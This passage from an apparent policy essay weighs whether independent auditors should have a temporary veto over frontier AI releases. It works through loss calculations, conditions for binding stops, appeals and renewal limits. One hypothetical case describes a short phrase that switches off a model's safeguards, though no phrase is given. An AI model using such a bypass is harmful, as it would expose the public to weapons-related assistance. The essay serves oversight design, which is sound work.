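Now suppose that either of them can stop a release. An unsafe model gets out only if both miss it. The developer misses 40% of the unsafe models and the auditor 20%, so if their errors are independent, 8% get out. The developer passes 98% of the safe models and the auditor 90%, so both pass 88.2% and the other 11.8% have to wait. The expected loss per model is then:

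(0.1 × 0.08 × 50) + (0.9 × 0.118) = 0.506

This is less than half the loss with the auditor in full control. Of 1,000 models, 8 unsafe ones get out instead of 20, while 106 safe ones have to wait instead of 90. The developer's own staff stop the other 12 unsafe models, which an auditor with full control would have released.

The result depends heavily on the two parties making different mistakes, which is less likely if they share attacks or AI tools. With a correlation of 0.25 between their misses, about 13 unsafe models get out and the loss rises to 0.75. With a correlation of 0.5, about 18 get out and the loss is 1.00, so a veto is barely better than full control. If the developer misses everything the auditor misses, the loss is 1.11, slightly worse than under full control, because the developer's check then catches nothing extra and still delays a few safe models. (These figures assume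 that the two still make independent mistakes about safe models.)

So an auditor that misses different unsafe models than the developer does can be better than one that catches more of them. An auditor that caught 70% of unsafe models, and whose misses were independent of the developer's, would reduce the loss to 0.71, compared with 1.00 for an auditor that caught 80% but whose misses had a correlation of 0.5 with the developer's.

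### Most of the stops would be mistaken

The auditor in this example stops 170 of every 1,000 models. Of those, 80 are unsafe and 90, or about 53%, are safe. A competent auditor can produce this result because safe models are nine times as common as unsafe ones, so even a fairly low error rate on them leads to many wrongful stops. The developer would have released 120 of the 170 models, and 88 of those 120, or 73%, are safe.

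Most vetoes will be mistaken, so the stops they impose should cost the developer as little as possible. Suppose a wrongful stop costs one unit if it lasts 90 days, and proportionally less if it is shorter. Suppose also that after 14 days a reviewer examines every stop the developer contests and lifts four out of five of the wrongful ones. The 88 wrongful stops would then cost about 29 units instead of 88.

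But the reviewer will also sometimes lift a justified stop, and each such mistake adds 50 units of loss. Letting through 2 of the 32 unsafe models would add 100 units, more than the review saved. A quick review therefore helps only if the reviewer rarely clears a dangerous model. When the evidence is mixed and the possible harm is this severe, the reviewer should leave the stop in place a little longer.

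Fixing the flaw is usually a better way to end a stop than arguing about it. In the biology case, two weeks might be enough for the developer to write its patch and for the auditor to try to break it.

There also has to be a rule for late reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed framework under which a federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have to evaluate models before release. The center couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The institute notes that the requirement would then bind only as far as the center had the staff to keep up. The opposite rule, under which a stop continues until somebody reviews it, would delay developers whenever the government was short of staff. A reasonable compromise would let an ordinary stop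 lapse, but extend it once, for a fixed period, if a second laboratory has reproduced the flaw.

Reviewers would be less rushed if disputes came up earlier. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner warned that anyone checking a model just before release would be under great pressure to finish quickly. She suggested assessing the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. An auditor who found the weakness in February could give the developer until April to fix it, and might not need a veto.

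### Seven conditions

Even a short veto should apply only to some findings. The conditions below combine the arguments from expertise, impartiality and institutional role. Raz, Hobbes and the other philosophers behind those arguments did not propose this list, and might have rejected some of its conditions.

| Condition | Main support | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| A standard existed before the test | Institutional role | The auditor would decide how much danger the public must accept |
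| Others can check the finding | Expertise | The developer couldn't tell whether deferring improved its decisions |
| The possible harm is grave or irreversible | Impartiality, as fairness to outsiders | Wrongful stops could do more harm than the stops prevented |
| The auditor had adequate access | Expertise | The auditor might know less than the developer |
| The auditor is independent | Impartiality | One interested judge would replace another |
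| The auditor gives its reasons | Expertise and institutional role | Nobody could spot a clear mistake |
| The developer can appeal | Institutional role | The auditor's mistakes would be final |

Audits in other fields normally use a standard fixed in advance. Raji and colleagues surveyed audits of subjects ranging from company accounts to organic food and found that nearly all had specific rules on what the auditor was checking. Fixing a standard in advance is harder for AI, because a developer that knows exactly which attacks the auditor will use can train its model to resist only those. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to write down their measures and criteria for success before they see any results, but also to be free to choose their methods and to widen an audit if they find something unexpected. An auditor can do both if the standard specifies the result a safeguard must achieve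 and leaves the choice of attacks open.

The standard must also specify how much testing is enough. Suppose the limit is one failure in fifty, and an auditor makes twenty attempts and gets past the safeguard once. The observed failure rate is 5%, but a safeguard that fails exactly 2% of the time, and so meets the limit, would fail at least once in twenty attempts about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33). If the standard left out the number of attempts, an auditor could block many acceptable models by chance.

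Whether others can check a finding depends partly on the auditor's records. Brundage and colleagues think another auditor should be able to repeat the work from the notes. The auditor can't publish a method for getting weapons advice out of a model, but a second laboratory could test it in confidence.

In the worked example, a veto does better than leaving the decision to the developer if an unsafe release is more than about 2.8 times as bad as a wrongful stop. The harm from a pandemic would easily exceed that threshold, while the harm from a chatbot's embarrassing replies would not. Apart from severity, it also matters whether the release can be reversed. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can get back every copy of a model that people have downloaded. The same flaw might therefore justify stopping the release of a downloadable model but only a quick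 patch to one the developer hosts.

How much access an auditor needs depends on what it is trying to show. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) offers a procedure for working out how much model access, data and computing power a given audit needs. A week's access may be enough to show that a safeguard is broken and justify a stop, but far too little to justify an approval.

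If poor access simply made a finding less binding, developers would have a reason to limit access. Brundage and colleagues would let AI auditors draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without a good reason. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework goes further and would make it a violation in itself if an evaluator had too little time or access to do a sound evaluation.

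Independence usually means independence from the developer, which matters most when an auditor approves a model. If an auditor that depends on a developer's money says the developer's model is dangerous, the warning is more believable because the auditor has a financial reason not to give it. Ties to a rival, or a reputation that depends on finding disasters, could bias an auditor toward stopping a model. An auditor with a veto should therefore have to disclose its work for competitors too.

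Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) give the most detailed published proposal for an audit with consequences in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They worry that AI now writes most of the code at leading developers and that staff no longer understand it. Auditors would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, as examiners question a student about a thesis. Staff could not use AI to produce their answers. If nobody could explain something important, the company would have to pause every release that depended on that work, including for internal use, until somebody could explain it.

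The people questioned would see a draft of the auditors' report and could ask for corrections. They or their managers could then appeal to a review board, which might be a regulator, an accrediting body or a team inside the company. The board would rely mainly on a record of the original meeting, so that people couldn't use an appeal to get extra time to study. The restrictions would stay in force during the appeal, and would also apply if the company failed to hold the meeting on time.

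Keeping restrictions in force during an appeal is sensible, because otherwise a developer could defeat any stop by appealing and launching immediately. The board therefore needs a deadline for deciding. A board run by the developer would also be a poor judge of its own appeal. In this example, the condition that others can check the finding is hard to meet, because two examiners may disagree about how well an engineer understands her own system. A recording and a written list of topics would at least let a second examiner judge the same answers.

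The biology case meets most of the seven conditions. The developer accepts the failure rate, the possible harm is grave, and the auditor needed only a week to demonstrate the flaw. But one failure in five did not breach any standard set beforehand, so the finding should not bind on its own. A legislature could change this by setting a limit, or by letting the auditor impose a 14-day stop while a public body decides whether the failure rate is acceptable.

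### Three harder cases

Suppose first that a developer's safety framework promises that outsiders will run a biology test after the last round of training. The developer trains a tested model further to make it more polite, and an auditor notices that the developer plans to launch it on Friday without repeating the test.

In another case, the auditor and the developer agree that a model can't design a dangerous pathogen today. The auditor thinks there is a 40% chance that users will get it to do so within six months by combining it with other software. The developer puts the chance at 5%.

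In a third case, an auditor finds on the night before a launch that one short phrase switches off a model's safeguards. A second laboratory gets the same result, and several biologists agree that the model's answers would help an amateur make a known pathogen.

| Position | Skipped test | Contested forecast | Imminent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise, by Raz's test | Binds only if developers are bad at judging which tests they can skip | Binds only if the auditor is known to forecast better | The developer must stop, mainly because it now knows of the danger |
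| Impartiality | The developer may not excuse itself | The developer shouldn't decide alone | The developer must wait for a neutral judge |
| Institutional role | Binds if a law or contract enforces the framework | Binds only if a law gives forecasts this force | Binds if the auditor has emergency powers |
| Leave it to the developer | No stop, but a regulator may punish the broken promise | No stop | No order, but lawsuits if the launch causes harm |
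| Leave it to the government | A regulator or court can order the test | The government weighs the forecasts | The government can order a stop |

**The skipped test.** The developer may say that politeness training has never changed the results of a biology test and that repeating the test would waste two weeks. It could easily be right, and the auditor may have no better idea whether the test matters. Raz's test therefore favors the developer, but the argument from impartiality counts against it, because the developer is judging its own excuse four days before a launch. It wrote the rule when it had no particular launch to protect, so the rule is more likely to be impartial than the excuse. Similarly, the students who read a case file before learning their side judged it more neutrally.

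The auditor should be able to insist on the test here. The stop would last only as long as the test, and the auditor could not forbid the launch if the model passed. A less important lapse, such as a manager signing a form two days late, should get only a line in the published report.

Anthropic's framework suggests a similar approach for government. An agency could seek remedies only for violations on a fixed list, such as a missing evaluation, and could not act on its own view of the risk. The remedies could include fines and a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation. But binding developers to their own promises gives them a reason to keep those promises vague, so a public body would have to set minimum requirements for every developer's framework.

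An auditor and a developer may not need to settle whether the chance of danger is 5% or 40% before agreeing to delay a release. If an unsafe release is 50 times as bad as a wrongful stop, waiting is better whenever the chance of danger is above one in 51, or about 2%. Both forecasts are above that, so both sides should want to wait. If an unsafe release is only 5 times as bad, the cutoff is one in six, or about 17%, and the decision depends on which forecast is right. The real disagreement may therefore be about how to weigh the harms, and neither an auditor nor a developer has a special right to decide that.

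A binding forecast would also let an auditor stop almost any model. With a cutoff of 2%, the auditor would only have to announce a 3% chance of disaster. Nobody could show that the number was wrong, and if the model stayed unreleased, nobody would ever find out. The auditor's forecast should therefore not stop a release by itself.

A forecast could still have some force. The developer might have to answer it in writing, and the two sides could agree on an early sign of danger, such as the model designing a harmless virus that works in the laboratory. If the sign appeared, the developer would have to stop. This would turn part of the forecast into a measurement against a standard. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Dario Amodei's November plan includes safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models further, which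 could work similarly.

The positions differ most clearly on this case. Elected governments often act on disputed forecasts, as when they stockpile vaccines, and voters can punish them for guessing badly. Someone who thinks only the government should decide can therefore accept a stop that would be hard to justify if a private auditor ordered it. But not everyone would want the government to go this far. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for letting the Commerce Department intervene only when a catastrophic risk is imminent.

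Anthropic's proposal would give private forecasts more influence than it first seems. It counts as a violation any finding, in the developer's own risk assessment or by an independent evaluator, that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Such a finding could easily rest on a forecast. In one version, the agency would have to persuade a court before it could stop anything, and it couldn't go to court without such a finding unless some other violation had occurred. So although the evaluator couldn't order the developer to stop, a lenient evaluator might effectively prevent anyone else from doing so.

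When an audit finds that a launch would cause imminent harm, everyone should agree that the launch must not go ahead. But people disagree about whether a developer that launched anyway would also be defying someone with a right to stop it. This disagreement matters in practice when the developer's chief scientist decides that the biologists behind the finding are wrong.

If only the government can stop a launch, the auditor has to report the danger and hope that an official acts in time. The FRONTIER Act would give a verifier up to 72 hours to refer a finding to the Secretary of Commerce, but a model can reach millions of people in an afternoon. An auditor with a short veto could stop the launch in the meantime. This is the strongest case for giving a private body binding power, and it holds even if one thinks the government should make every lasting decision.

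Some of the seven conditions can be relaxed in an emergency. A broad standard such as "imminent catastrophic risk" would be enough, the auditor's reasons could fit on a page, and the appeal could come afterward. Someone else should still have to check the finding, since a second laboratory may need only a few hours to try a short phrase.

The stop should also be as narrow as the danger allows. In the version of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives, an emergency order could be limited to certain users, purposes or means of access, so a hospital might keep using a model that the public couldn't. In other cases, stopping the release wouldn't be enough because, as Toner pointed out, people inside a company can misuse an unreleased model and adversaries may get hold of it.

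### Whether vetoes reward excessive caution

An auditor with a veto might stop nearly every model, because auditors have more to fear from passing an unsafe model than from stopping a safe one. The next table adds an overcautious auditor, which catches 90% of unsafe models but also stops half of the safe ones, and shows the loss per 1,000 models.

| Who can stop a release | Loss if an unsafe release is 50 times as bad | Loss if it is 5 times as bad |
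|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 2,018 | 218 |
| Careful auditor only | 1,090 | 190 |
| Developer or careful auditor | 506 | 146 |
| Developer or overcautious auditor | 659 | 479 |
| Nobody releases anything | 900 | 900 |

Giving the overcautious auditor a veto is still far better than having no veto when the possible harm is very grave, but it more than doubles the loss when the possible harm is moderate. This is the main reason to restrict vetoes to grave harms, however much one trusts the auditors.

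In the last row, where an unsafe release is 50 times as bad, releasing nothing does better than leaving the decision to the developer, and even better than giving a careful auditor full control. This uncomfortable result arises because the table counts each wrongful stop once, as a delay of fixed length. An auditor that stopped everything would delay the same models repeatedly, and the loss to the people who needed them would keep growing. The numbers therefore support a veto only if the stops are temporary.

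It is hard to penalize auditors for being too cautious. Fathom likes the FRONTIER Act partly because the government could revoke a verifier's license if its work didn't "hold up in the field". But a model that an auditor has stopped never reaches the field, so this threat mostly punishes leniency. Fining an auditor for every stop that a reviewer overturned would be too harsh, because an auditor whose stops were never overturned would probably be missing many dangerous models. Even the careful auditor in the example is wrong about 73% of the time when it stops a model that the developer would have released. If it were fined for each mistake, it would soon stop only the most obviously dangerous models.

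A better check would be to compare auditors with one another, using test models that include some sound ones. Another check would be to ration vetoes. Bodkin and colleagues give their auditors a budget of audits, so they must choose the most important work to examine. An auditor might similarly get four 14-day stops a year for each developer and need a public body's permission for a fifth, which would give it a reason not to use one on a trivial flaw. The limit would be dangerous if a developer had five serious flaws in a year, so uses of the emergency power shouldn't count toward it.

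Nobody knows how cautious real auditors would be, but a fairly cheap trial could help show this. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that the first trial of their audits should not restrict anything. An auditor could likewise spend a year recording which releases it would have stopped, for how long and why, while the developer still decided what to release. If the auditor would have stopped half the releases over flaws that a second auditor thought minor, that would be a strong argument against giving it a veto. In a case of imminent harm, it would be unethical for the auditor only to keep a record, and it would have to warn someone who could act.

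### Whether temporary stops become permanent

Governments are bad at ending temporary powers. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a US national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure examined the law in a hearing, *Never-Ending Emergencies* (2023).

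Stops on AI models could go the same way, and they would do the damage in much less than forty years. OpenAI released a successor to a shelved model in under two months. If a competitor's models improve that quickly, a 90-day stop that an official renews twice may be as bad for the developer as a ban.

The FRONTIER Act includes other safeguards against this besides requiring a new finding for every renewal. An emergency order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once those conditions were met or the danger had passed. A developer could apply to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary also couldn't issue a second provisional order over much the same conduct unless the facts had materially changed.

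These limits are useful, but the official who imposed the stop would also decide whether to renew it, just as presidents renew their own emergency declarations. An official who has publicly called a model dangerous will be reluctant to say later that it isn't. Under the better approach in Anthropic's framework, a provisional emergency remedy would end after a set period unless a court upheld it, so someone with no reputation at stake in the original decision would have to agree to continue it.

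A private auditor's stop should follow the same principle more strictly. The auditor shouldn't be able to renew it. Only a public body could extend it, and only a court could extend it a second time. An auditor might try to get around this by announcing a new flaw every two weeks. One answer, based on the rule against repeated provisional orders, is to make the auditor report every flaw it knows about at once and allow a second stop only for a flaw it couldn't reasonably have found before the first.

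Some stops ought to last, however. If a developer can't find a way to keep its model from helping people make weapons, a sensible official would renew the stop every 90 days, and the length of the delay would not be evidence of abuse. Bodkin and colleagues' restrictions have no fixed end date and last until the auditors have verified that the company has fixed the problem. This prevents a company from waiting for the restrictions to run out, but it also means that a slow auditor can keep them in place after the problem is fixed. A stop should therefore end as soon as the developer has fixed the flaw, and if the auditor hasn't tested the fix within, say, ten days of receiving it, the developer should be able to take the fix to another accredited auditor.
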